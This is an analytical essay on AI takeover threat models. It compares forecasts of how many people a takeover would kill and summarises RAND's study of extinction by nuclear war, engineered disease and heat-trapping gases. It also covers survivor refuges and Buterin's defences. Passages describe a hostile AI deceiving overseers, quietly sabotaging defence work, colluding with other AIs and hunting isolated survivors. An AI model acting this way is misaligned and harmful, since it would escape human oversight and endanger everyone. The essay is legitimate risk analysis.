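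In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but he puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He estimates that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods that most of their members don't believe in. He argues that because the gain is so small, even a tiny preference for or against people would outweigh it.

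Christiano ranks the reasons for killing differently from Soares. He thinks the most likely is a conflict between powerful AIs, where one could win by moving a few days faster or by seizing what people own. Next come weak AIs that kill people during a takeover because they have no other way to make them harmless, and AIs with particular preferences, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers complete indifference possible but less likely than any of these. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. They therefore disagree partly about takeoff, and a rapid one with a clear winner would remove Christiano's leading reason for mass death.

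Soares answered that he had argued only about a wholly indifferent AI, and he later added a note clarifying this. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity instead of preserving existing people, an outcome he counts as death. Similarly, humans who decided to protect nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

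### Whether slight concern is likely

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work, Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth just because doing so would take little of its energy. Seen from the sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an AI that enclosed the sun and left a gap for the Earth's light would lose that fraction of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to the same fraction of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is $77. Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. He could spend the money if he wanted to, but his wealth alone doesn't give him a reason to.

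This defeats the argument that superintelligences would spare the Earth simply because space is large. It doesn't affect Greenblatt's estimate, because he accepts that a completely indifferent AI would let people die. His 85% is the probability that the AI would have some reason not to. He thinks it might care a little about people as a result of its training, or someone else might reward it for sparing them. The reward could come from an alien civilisation that the AI met later, or from a distant party that it never contacts. The latter arrangement is known as acausal trade, where each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

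One reader of the Redwood Research notes followed the same reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. The reader's estimate includes about 1% for preferences learned in training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of reality who had solved alignment, and 5–10% for dealings with aliens. If Greenblatt's 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough stays the same, the chance that such a motive exists and is enough falls to 8–12%. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in about nine takeovers out of ten, before any allowance for AIs that don't want to expand. This one estimate can account for almost the whole gap between a forecast of partial loss and one of near-certain death.

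Another objection, from a commenter, is that an AI with "slight" concern for people might still not spare them, because a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people to one without them, but prefer an extra galaxy to keeping the people. Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he meant enough for the AI to give up a billionth of its resources, however much those could buy. He thinks even fairly calculating people wouldn't kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. The commenter thought this reluctance was peculiar to human minds and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share it.

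Humans are a single example, with no superintelligence to compare them with, which limits both Greenblatt's case and any confident claim that an AI would care only about total resources. Greenblatt became somewhat less hopeful after the discussion. He put the chance that an AI cares enough to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on people at about 35%, and the chance that trade would be a sufficient incentive, provided the AI cares about such trade, at about 75%. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one sufficient reason would be 84%, but he accepts that they are correlated, which lowers the figure. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25% to about 35%.

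Yudkowsky and Soares still think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, as they write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* on the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Levin's estimate of 89%

Levin, who forecast either few deaths or almost total loss, directly disputes Greenblatt's numbers. He doubts that people would sit by while factories made the planet uninhabitable. He thinks they would fight desperately if the oceans were boiling, and would either beat the AI before its lead became decisive or give it a reason to exterminate them. Industry could kill billions by accident and spare the rest only if the AI disarmed humanity almost at once and cared just enough about people to avoid massacring them, but not enough to prevent billions of deaths.

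He also questions whether a hostile AI would calculate so carefully what it would lose by sparing people. He observes that when current systems defy their users, they have often slipped into a deluded or openly malicious persona. A later system might do something similar and kill people even if doing so badly harmed its own interests. If he is right, calculations about lost galaxies are little help in predicting what the AI would do.

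Levin puts the expected share of people killed in a takeover at around 89%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin doesn't show his calculation, but his other estimates suggest one. If everyone dies in his 29% of extinction or near-extinction cases, and half of humanity dies on average in his 8% of middle cases, expected deaths are 29 + 4, or 33 percentage points. Dividing that by the 37% of cases in the two groups combined gives 89%. Levin therefore appears to count a case as a takeover only if more than 1% of people die. Greenblatt also counts bloodless takeovers, which would lower Levin's figure if he included them, so part of the gap may come from their different definitions.

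### Extinction a century after takeover

None of these percentages gives a date. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, two economists, supply a way to add one in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They set time *t* = 0 at the moment of takeover and write *m*(*t*) for the extinction hazard, the rate at which humanity runs the risk of dying out at time *t*. The probability that humanity is still alive at time *t* is then

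M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard since the takeover. If the hazard stays constant at *m* a year, the formula becomes M(t) = e⁻ᵐᵗ, and humanity survives 1/*m* years on average.

Suppose that AIs seize power in a single day in 2040 and that humanity then has a 1% chance of going extinct each year. Humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving the first year and a 37% chance of reaching 2140, and would last 100 years on average. Even this small yearly risk would make extinction likely within a century, whether or not the AIs had planned it when they took over.

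Greenblatt's 25% covers 300 years, and very different hazards could produce it. The last two rows of this table both end at that figure, the first by spreading the hazard evenly and the second by putting all of it into the first year:

| Hazard after takeover | Alive after 1 year | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| About 0.1% every year | 99.9% | 99% | 91% | 75% |
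| All of it in the first year, then none | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Greenblatt doesn't say which pattern he expects. The main cause of extinction he describes would do most of its damage while industry was growing fastest, so the risk would probably be high for a few years or decades and then fall sharply. People who survived that period in shelters or under the AI's protection might be fairly safe afterwards.

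Growiec and Prettner describe several other patterns. They set the chance of survival to zero from the moment of takeover if the AI cares nothing for people, which is a simplification, since people cut off from food and power would take days to years to die. An AI that values only part of what people need may keep them alive until it discovers a technology that lets it stop supplying the rest, such as fresh water or breathable air. Their chance of survival then drops from 100% to zero. In a third case, the risk rises slowly as a booming economy builds up pollution or dangerous weapons that the AI fails to take seriously. People might also come to depend on an AI that runs everything and then stops working long after the takeover, leaving them with machines that nobody knows how to operate.

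## The case that killing every human would be very hard

Greenblatt and Levin disagree about whether an AI would want people dead, but both assume it could kill them all. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, set motive aside and asked whether it could. RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published the resulting report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025.

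### The RAND study

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, too scattered and too adaptable. The team then looked for a counterexample, which had to end in extinction. Much public discussion uses a looser standard. People who estimate the probability of "doom" may mean extinction, collapse or the loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.

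The team examined how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change, which people often call existential dangers, to cause extinction. It found no plausible way to do so with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland.

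Famine might still kill most of humanity. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mainly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Another group of modellers expects less smoke and a milder outcome. Five billion deaths would leave about as many people as were alive in the early 1960s.

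The RAND team couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but couldn't determine whether it was likely. Vermeer thinks an engineered disease could probably be almost 100% lethal and spread rapidly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would then have to reach and kill the people in them, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length.

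The RAND team judged that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles, but deliberate warming might. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer writes that a mass of these gases smaller than the world's annual plastic production could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team found it unclear what AI would contribute.

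Vermeer's summary, that killing everyone would be very hard but not completely impossible, therefore makes RAND's hypothesis sound stronger than it turned out to be. The team thought one of its three methods might refute the hypothesis, and it couldn't tell whether another did. But deliberate warming would kill people slowly. An AI would have to run a large chemical industry in secret, probably for years, and the planet would then need more time to heat up.

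Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without human maintainers.

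Assigning each of these a small probability and multiplying them would be a mistake, because they aren't independent. An AI that could deceive governments for years would probably also be good at gaining control of factories. Vermeer himself thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The first requirement, that the AI aims to cause human extinction, is the most doubtful. Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, and that may be true of the three methods the team studied. But Greenblatt worries mainly about industrial expansion, which would kill people as a by-product. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a similar danger, in which an AI indifferent to human survival alters the Earth's environment on a large scale.

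### The arithmetic of survivors

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive (820,000 in a population of 8.2 billion). Each additional nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten, so a rate of 99.999% would leave 82,000 and one of 99.9999% would leave 8,200. The rate would have to reach about 99.99999999% before the expected number of survivors fell below one.

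These percentages combine two ways of surviving. Some people might live through an attack that reached them, and others might be somewhere it never reached. Let *N* be the population, *c* the share of people the attack reaches, and *d* the share of those people who die. The number of survivors is then

S = N × (1 − c × d).

If an attack reaches 99.9% of people and kills them all, 8.2 million people survive. A deadlier weapon wouldn't change that number, because the attack already kills everyone it reaches. The AI would have to reach more people, which is why RAND's team paid so much attention to communities that isolate themselves. The team also noted that an attacker could combine methods. A disease wouldn't need to be as lethal if the attacker had another way to kill its survivors.

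The chance of continuing the species also depends on where the survivors are. If one person in 10,000 lives, 820,000 people are left. Spread evenly, that is 500 in a city of five million and two in a town of 20,000, and many would never find one another. An island of 5,000 people that the attack missed would still have its families, boats and fields, so its people might have a better chance of continuing the species than 820,000 scattered strangers.

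Even if a large enough group survived, humanity could still die out later. The RAND team warns that survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

### How many people it takes to rebuild

Vermeer says that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Estimates like this come from conservation biology, which defines a minimum viable population as the smallest one with a given chance of lasting for a given time. Its size depends heavily on the chance and time a biologist chooses. A population that will probably last a century may be much too small to be almost certain of lasting a thousand years.

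The best-known guideline is the 50/500 rule, which the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed in 1980. It says that a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term. The effective size, *Nₑ*, is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. In the standard model, the share of its diversity that a population keeps after *t* generations is

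(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ.

A population with an effective size of 50 loses 1% of its genetic diversity each generation. After ten generations, or about 250 years for humans, it still has about 90%.

Real populations have to be larger than these thresholds because some individuals have many offspring and others have none. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites a recommendation that the actual population should be five to ten times the effective size, which raises Franklin's numbers to 250–500 individuals for the short term and 2,500–5,000 for the long term. It also cites research on 102 vertebrate populations, which needed a median of 5,816 adults. Vermeer's "few thousand" is therefore a fairly ordinary figure for long-term survival.

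Biologists still disagree about the thresholds. A study of otters, *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, reports that Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook wanted to raise the 50/500 rule to 100/1,000, while Jamieson and Allendorf thought it was sufficient as it stood. According to *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, estimates of the long-term effective size once ranged from 500 to 5,000 but have since settled between 500 and 1,000.

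Researchers who plan space voyages lasting many generations have estimated the minimum number of people needed, and their estimates vary much more. *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel* (2018) gives 98, while a study by Moore gives 150–180 and one by Smith gives 14,000–44,000. The estimate of 98 assumes that the crew follows a mating scheme that minimises inbreeding, which survivors of a catastrophe would be unlikely to do.

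Much of the remaining difference comes from assumptions about later disasters. *World ships* (2020) explains that Moore was thinking of small human groups in the past, which could usually move elsewhere when conditions became bad. Smith expected a catastrophe to strike a ship sooner or later, and the people aboard would have nowhere to go. Survivors on Earth would be in the situation Moore had in mind after a pandemic that left the land unharmed, but in Smith's if only one island remained habitable.

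These thresholds have little bearing on whether an AI could kill everyone quickly. Forty people on an island might be too few to found a lasting population, but they could live out their lives there and have children and grandchildren. Humanity wouldn't be extinct until the last of their descendants died.

### Who a first attack might miss

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have studied which countries are best placed to survive a global catastrophe. They ranked 20 island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and singled out Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, according to Global & Disaster Medicine. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* (2022), they argued that some Southern Hemisphere islands might also survive a severe loss of sunlight and help rebuild civilisation. They later found support for their pandemic work in islands' relatively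 good record during COVID-19, though *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* also discusses the weaknesses of even the best candidates.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 documents on seven hazards, including nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics. It finds no place on Earth resilient to all seven, although Australia comes closest. Large islands can close their borders, and the surrounding ocean moderates their climate, but they may run short of fuel and medicine if trade stops. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry but produce plenty of food, and some of their people could continue a traditional way of life.

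About a thousand people spend the winter at Antarctic stations, which ships and aircraft can't easily reach for months. Their isolation would protect them from a pandemic, but they depend on imported food and couldn't farm on the ice. A nuclear submarine produces its own air and fresh water, but its food usually lasts about three months, after which the crew would have to come ashore. Turchin and Green address this problem in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* by suggesting an island as the base for a submarine refuge, together with underground bunkers. They also argue that the number and variety of the world's islands make it more likely that one of them would offer protection.

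A bunker protects people only as long as its supplies last. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) therefore look for refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and independent of the Earth's surface. Independence from the surface would let people survive if a catastrophe made it uninhabitable, but it is the hardest of the three to achieve, because people underground would have to produce food and deal with their waste. Baum and colleagues also consider refuges beyond the Earth for the same reasons.

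Uncontacted peoples in the Amazon and elsewhere already live without electricity or imported food, so the collapse of industrial society might barely affect them. But they are highly vulnerable to disease if someone brings it to them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

Some of these groups could survive for months but be unable to rebuild a population. A submarine crew of about 130 people, most of them men, would be a poor founding population, and so would the staff of most polar stations. Island populations and uncontacted peoples are better placed to rebuild because they include children and older people and already have ways of getting food.

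### An attacker that searches

Most research on refuges concerns disasters that don't target survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. But natural hazards don't target survivors either, so humanity's record of surviving them is little help in predicting what would happen if something intelligent hunted the survivors.

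A hostile AI could also read the rankings of the best places to survive a catastrophe. Australia's farmland, ports, coal, gas and population of about 27 million would be valuable after a nuclear winter, but would also make it an obvious target. Border controls keep out infected travellers but wouldn't stop an air attack. The best place to hide from an AI might be somewhere that ranks badly, such as a poor, thinly populated forest region with no port.

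The groups most able to rebuild humanity would also tend to be the easiest to detect. If each person needs a fifth of a hectare of crops, 5,000 people need ten square kilometres of fields, which satellites could easily photograph. A single family living by hunting would be much harder to find, but it couldn't rebuild humanity.

Having many hiding places would make it more likely that somebody survives, but less so if the same methods work against most of them. Suppose there are 100 isolated groups and the AI has a 95% chance of eliminating each one. If the outcomes were independent, its chance of eliminating them all would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance would probably be higher, because the AI would probably use the same satellites and drones against every group. If these worked against the first 50, they would probably work against most of the others too.

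The search would still take time. Suppose that the AI looks for *n* groups at once, has the same chance of finding each of them on any day, and takes an average of *T* days to find a given group. Treating the searches as independent, the average time until it finds the last one is approximately

T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

If survivors hid in 1,000 groups and each stayed hidden for 30 days on average, the AI would find the last group after about 225 days. Another 9,000 similar groups would add only about 69 days. A single group with a much better hiding place could cause a longer delay. If the AI needed ten years on average to find that group, the whole search would take at least ten years on average. An AI could avoid this delay only by finding the survivors in advance or using a weapon that reached them wherever they were.

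### Whether survivors could threaten the AI

Survivors without industry would pose little threat to an AI that had won. A population of 5,000 farmers growing by 2% a year would reach about 36,000 after a century, which is too few to run a modern chip industry. The AI could also watch for any attempt to build one.

Submarines armed with nuclear missiles are an important exception, because one crew could destroy many power stations and data centres in a day. An AI would therefore have a strong reason to disable or capture these submarines before it attacked. People with access to surviving laboratories or weapons might also threaten the AI in the first months, especially if it still had only a few sites. The danger would fall as the AI spread its equipment around the world and the survivors used up their fuel and ammunition.

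### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after RAND's report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND had studied. It argued that RAND's team was trying to predict the actions of something far more intelligent than themselves.

The objection is fair, because RAND's hypothesis covered every scenario and three examples can't establish it. Industrial expansion is one method the study left out. But, like Yudkowsky's comparison with chess, the objection doesn't show that the killing would be quick.

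The Observatory's main argument is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The dead were about 0.013% of the population, which would be about a million people at today's world population. The Observatory argues that an AI might need even less violence, because it could manipulate what people believe or pay them to help.

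Rotterdam is imperfect evidence for this. When the Dutch commanders surrendered, the German army had already been fighting in their country for four days, and they had reason to expect that most people would survive the surrender. The Dutch government had fled to London, and the Dutch East Indies remained outside German control. An AI that forced a government to surrender might also lack immediate control over that government's distant islands or submarines. But it could still control most of the world, and the people outside its reach might be unable to reverse the result.

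Control of a country can make killing easier. After the Dutch surrender, the occupiers used detailed population records to identify Jews, and they murdered about three quarters of those living in the Netherlands. Thousands survived in hiding, mostly because other people fed and sheltered them. If an AI were trying to kill everyone, the people who might offer shelter would be targets too.

The Observatory adds that an AI in control could bring about extinction by any means and over any length of time. This is a strong answer to RAND's point about isolated communities, because the AI could wait for their supplies to run out or search for them over several decades. But it depends on dropping the claim that everyone would die quickly. It also assumes that the AI stays in control and keeps wanting people dead, or at least doesn't start caring whether they live.

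### How much of RAND's conclusion holds

RAND's conclusion is most convincing for an AI that hasn't yet taken control and tries to kill everyone in one attack. The AI would need to hit ships, bunkers and remote islands at almost the same time, or start searching for survivors while its enemies could still fight back. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins likewise call total extinction "a very high bar", even if several of the catastrophes they discuss happened together. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to have a weapon that could kill everyone, but none of the weapons RAND studied could easily do so within days.

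The conclusion is much weaker if the AI has already taken over. Vermeer opposes stopping AI development and recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful warming gases and improving disease surveillance. Those measures could deprive an AI of weapons during a struggle for control, but they would do little against an AI that already ran the factories and surveillance systems, because it could make new weapons and ignore the restrictions. Isolated survivors might then live for years or centuries, but their survival would depend increasingly on the AI's goals.

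## The case that defences and rival AIs would blunt an attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks how well an attack would work against people who had spent years improving their defences. In *My response to AI 2027*, he accepts the AI 2027 scenario's rapid progress for the sake of argument, though he expects superhuman AI to arrive later than 2027. He challenges only the ending, in which the AI kills everyone. By 2029 the people in the scenario can cure cancer and ageing and copy human minds into computers, so Buterin finds it inconsistent that they have no better protection against disease or hacking than people have today. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

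Buterin applies this argument to biological weapons, hacking and mass persuasion. He thinks people could resist all three well enough to keep the AI from winning quickly and completely, though he doesn't expect a clean victory for humanity either.

### Disease and the factor of 18

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. Precautions lower the number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows while that number averages more than one, and dies out when it averages less than one.

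Buterin gives rough figures for three precautions. Cleaner air, through filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, might cut transmission by a factor of 4. Devices that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it by a factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the nose and lungs might add a factor of 1.5. Together these give

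4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

Buterin estimates that defences could cut transmission by an overall factor of 10 to 20, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known. Epidemiologists usually put its R0, the average number of people each case infects in a population without immunity, at 12 to 18. Cutting transmission by a factor of 10 would reduce that to between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. A factor of 18 would reduce it to between 0.67 and 1, so outbreaks would shrink or, if R0 is 18, barely sustain themselves. His claim about measles therefore needs a factor near the top of his range, although he thinks better technology could exceed that range.

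The figure of 18 also assumes that everybody adopts all three precautions. Suppose that a precaution covers a share *a* of the situations in which people infect one another, and cuts transmission there by a factor *k*. The share of transmission that remains is

1 − a + a/k.

If each precaution covers 80% of situations, cleaner air leaves 40% of transmission, early isolation leaves 47% and the immune boost leaves 73%. Together they leave about 14% (0.40 × 0.47 × 0.73), so they cut transmission by a factor of about 7 instead of 18. Each measles case would then infect 1.6 to 2.5 others, so measles would still spread. A disease with an R0 of 3, roughly that of the original strain of COVID-19, would die out.

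Multiplying the factors also assumes that each precaution works equally well whatever the others do. In practice, they would prevent some of the same infections. Office air filters and early isolation both help stop a sick worker from infecting colleagues, and a worker who isolates at home may still infect the family. The true combined factor would probably be lower than the product.

A successful defence of this kind would prevent a worldwide epidemic, but it wouldn't protect people whom the attacker infected directly. If each case infects 0.67 others, each direct infection leads to about three cases in total, since 1/(1 − 0.67) ≈ 3. An attack that directly infected a million people would still be a terrible disaster, with about three million cases, or less than 0.04% of humanity.

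An engineered disease might be more contagious than measles, and the one in *AI 2027* spreads without symptoms until the AI activates it. Buterin proposes constantly checking the environment for unfamiliar genetic material. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this because they find only sequences that are already known. He doubts that a disease could spread worldwide unnoticed if there were enough detectors that could. He concedes that his precautions don't cover mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) or mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks neither could produce a sudden and complete victory.

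### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, though many security professionals think software will always contain flaws for attackers to find. He reasons that a developer with an AI that finds flaws can use it before releasing a program, leaving nothing for an attacker with the same tool. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker who alone had such a tool would find plenty of flaws. He also expects flaws to persist in unimportant programs and in programs whose intended behaviour is hard to specify. But the systems that keep people alive are very important, and their main security requirement, that no intruder can take control, is easy to specify.

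*AI 2027* supposes vast numbers of superintelligent copies thinking thousands of times faster than people. Buterin argues that if these copies couldn't write software without such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument that secure software is possible, but a weaker one that hospitals and power companies would have installed it by 2030, since they would have to replace old programs and sometimes the chips that run them.

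An AI might not need to overcome any defences if it could persuade people not to build them. Buterin proposes a more fragmented media, so that no single channel reaches everyone, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device and warns the owner about manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with an AI adviser slightly less capable than itself. If decisions made over a few years settle the outcome, as in *AI 2027*, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have good advisers.

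Kokotajlo (2025), reposting the essay as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that nobody in the race ending ever learns how to make an AI loyal to its owner, though OpenBrain believes it has. Some smaller company might manage it in 2028 with a less capable AI, but by then Agent-5 could obstruct its work through regulation and distractions. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could test an AI for misalignment by then. With a reliable test, they could reject a misaligned adviser even without knowing how to build a loyal one.

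### What a partial defence would achieve

Buterin names three conditions for his defences to work on a large scale:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the hostile AI doesn't control all of them.
2. The hostile AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.
3. It doesn't control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

The first condition depends on choices that governments have yet to make. They might all buy their security from one company, or they might combine local technology with open-source software that anyone can inspect. An attacker usually needs only one way in, but an AI trying to kill everyone at once would fail if even one country's defences held. Defenders would lose that advantage if every country depended on the same software and shared its flaws.

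Kokotajlo agrees that meeting the three conditions could prevent a sudden strike that kills everyone, but he denies that it would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. Even if France kept its power grid and networks running, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the combined industry of the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, also doubts that AI-run police forces could match a national military. A government might buy its military AIs from several companies to reduce this danger, but those AIs could all be misaligned.

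Buterin's reply to this kind of objection is that a defence doesn't have to win. An AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail could deter it from attacking at all. To see when this works, let *W* be the value to the AI of complete victory, *F* the value of a partly failed attack, *V* the value of keeping the peace, and *q* the chance of complete success. The AI gains by attacking only if

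q > (V − F) / (W − F).

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the AI, peace 95 and a failed attack 0 (all values here are invented). The AI should attack only if its chance of complete success exceeds 95%, so a defence with even a 10% chance of holding would deter it. But suppose a partly failed attack is still worth 90, because the AI can finish the war slowly with its factories and drones. The threshold then drops to 50%, and the same defence no longer deters it.

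Deterrence is therefore most plausible while people, or AIs loyal to them, can still retaliate, and least plausible once the hostile AI runs most of the world's industry and weapons, as it does in mid-2030 in the *AI 2027* scenario. Buterin's defences and someone able to punish an attack would both have to be in place before then.

Kokotajlo concedes that reality would probably be "a lot less... clean" than his scenario, because history is usually messy and he and his co-authors were trying to keep the story short. He can imagine a chaotic war in place of the sudden biological attack. He still thinks humanity's prospects would be grim once its government trusted a deceptive superintelligence, which would have both greater skill and a stronger position. The concession matters more for how long the killing would take than for who would win. A messy war could last months or years, and each failed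 attack would leave more survivors for the AI to find.

### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, raised the most damaging objection in Kokotajlo's discussion. All the defences Buterin describes would come from AI, and in *AI 2027* the best AIs belong to one hostile coalition. If a filter or detector would hinder them, they could choose not to invent it or supply a poor version. Kokotajlo agrees, and imagines the leading AI companies spending 2028 buying, joining or crushing their competitors, leaving almost nobody else to develop the protective devices.

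Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, answered that this kind of sabotage might expose the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ways to protect people and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of misalignment. It could then train the AI not to hold ideas back, which might also remove the misalignment.

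Kokotajlo thinks an AI could run many impressive defence projects but leave out the few that would stop it, and that this could disappoint people without alarming them. He compares the AI to OpenAI. If OpenAI's leaders cared greatly about preventing a dangerous concentration of power, he says, they would spend money on better ways of governing the company and lobby for laws that forced rivals to do the same. Their failure to do so doesn't convince most people that they are malicious, because there is no consensus that they ought to.

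The comparison works best for a company whose leaders already trust the AI. Finnveden pointed out that an overwhelming majority of the public, backed by the American government, probably could force OpenAI to change, and that a company's entire staff might have similar power over its AI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company united in its suspicion of the AI would be in a different situation. Davidson doubted that a real company would go to so much trouble, and thought the effort might fail.

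Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, put a more general challenge to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. He asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by conversations with AI, and why nobody had built one before it was needed. He added that even COVID-19 hadn't led to massive spending on defences against the next pandemic. His examples show that people often don't build defences they could build, which is a serious problem for an argument that depends on nearly universal adoption. They don't show that defence is technically harder than attack.

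Buterin agrees with his critics that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore worries about plans to build one dominant AI and trust it to be benevolent, and wants powerful AI to be widely available. Kokotajlo shares the worry about a single dominant AI, but would prefer an international agreement to govern development. They disagree mainly about whether several comparable AIs, at least one of them on humanity's side, are likely to exist when the danger comes.

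### Whether six months is a long time

Kokotajlo fears that AIs defending humanity would lose if they were six months behind the hostile ones, because takeoff would be so fast. The leading AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed, or sabotage their precautions. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another. But at least one of their AIs would have to be trustworthy, and he expects that making it trustworthy would set its company back by more than three months.

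Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because building the physical equipment for a takeover would take years. He concludes that it might be enough for one company to solve alignment even if the others failed, which is a reason not to merge all the projects.

Both can be right, depending on how quickly machines can change the physical world. Suppose a hostile AI needs three years to build what it would use in an attack, and the defenders start six months later but need only two years. They finish six months before the attacker. If AI made all construction ten times faster and the attacker still had a six-month lead, the attacker would finish in about four months and the defenders after more than eight. A lead that was harmless when factories grew slowly would then be decisive. The defenders would also need to keep an attacker from striking early once it saw the filters and detectors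 going up.

### Whether rival AIs would side with one another

Several AIs of similar strength would protect people only if some of them opposed the others. Finnveden, like Yudkowsky, expected misaligned superintelligences to side with one another. He argued in Kokotajlo's discussion that they would probably share the gains if no aligned superintelligence existed. Demski added that even hundreds of companies might build similar AIs, because they would use similar data and methods.

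A commenter replied that one of the AIs might do better by betraying the rest. Suppose three AIs plan to share the reachable universe equally, and humanity offers one of them 80% of it for help against the other two. If the plot has a 90% chance of success, an AI that stays in it has an expected share of 0.9 × 33%, or about 30%. Betrayal gives it a larger expected share if there is more than about a 38% chance (30% ÷ 80%) that humanity wins with its help and then keeps its promise.

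Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, considered such a deal worthless to people. They couldn't force a superintelligence to keep its side, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty might contain a hidden flaw. It would turn on them once they stopped being useful.

Davidson was more optimistic about people as partners for AIs. People have courts and a record of upholding contracts, while an AI that is lying and breaking the law to seize power gives other AIs little reason to trust it. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for the same reason. He also noted that people don't need to offer most of the universe to an AI that would be satisfied with much less.

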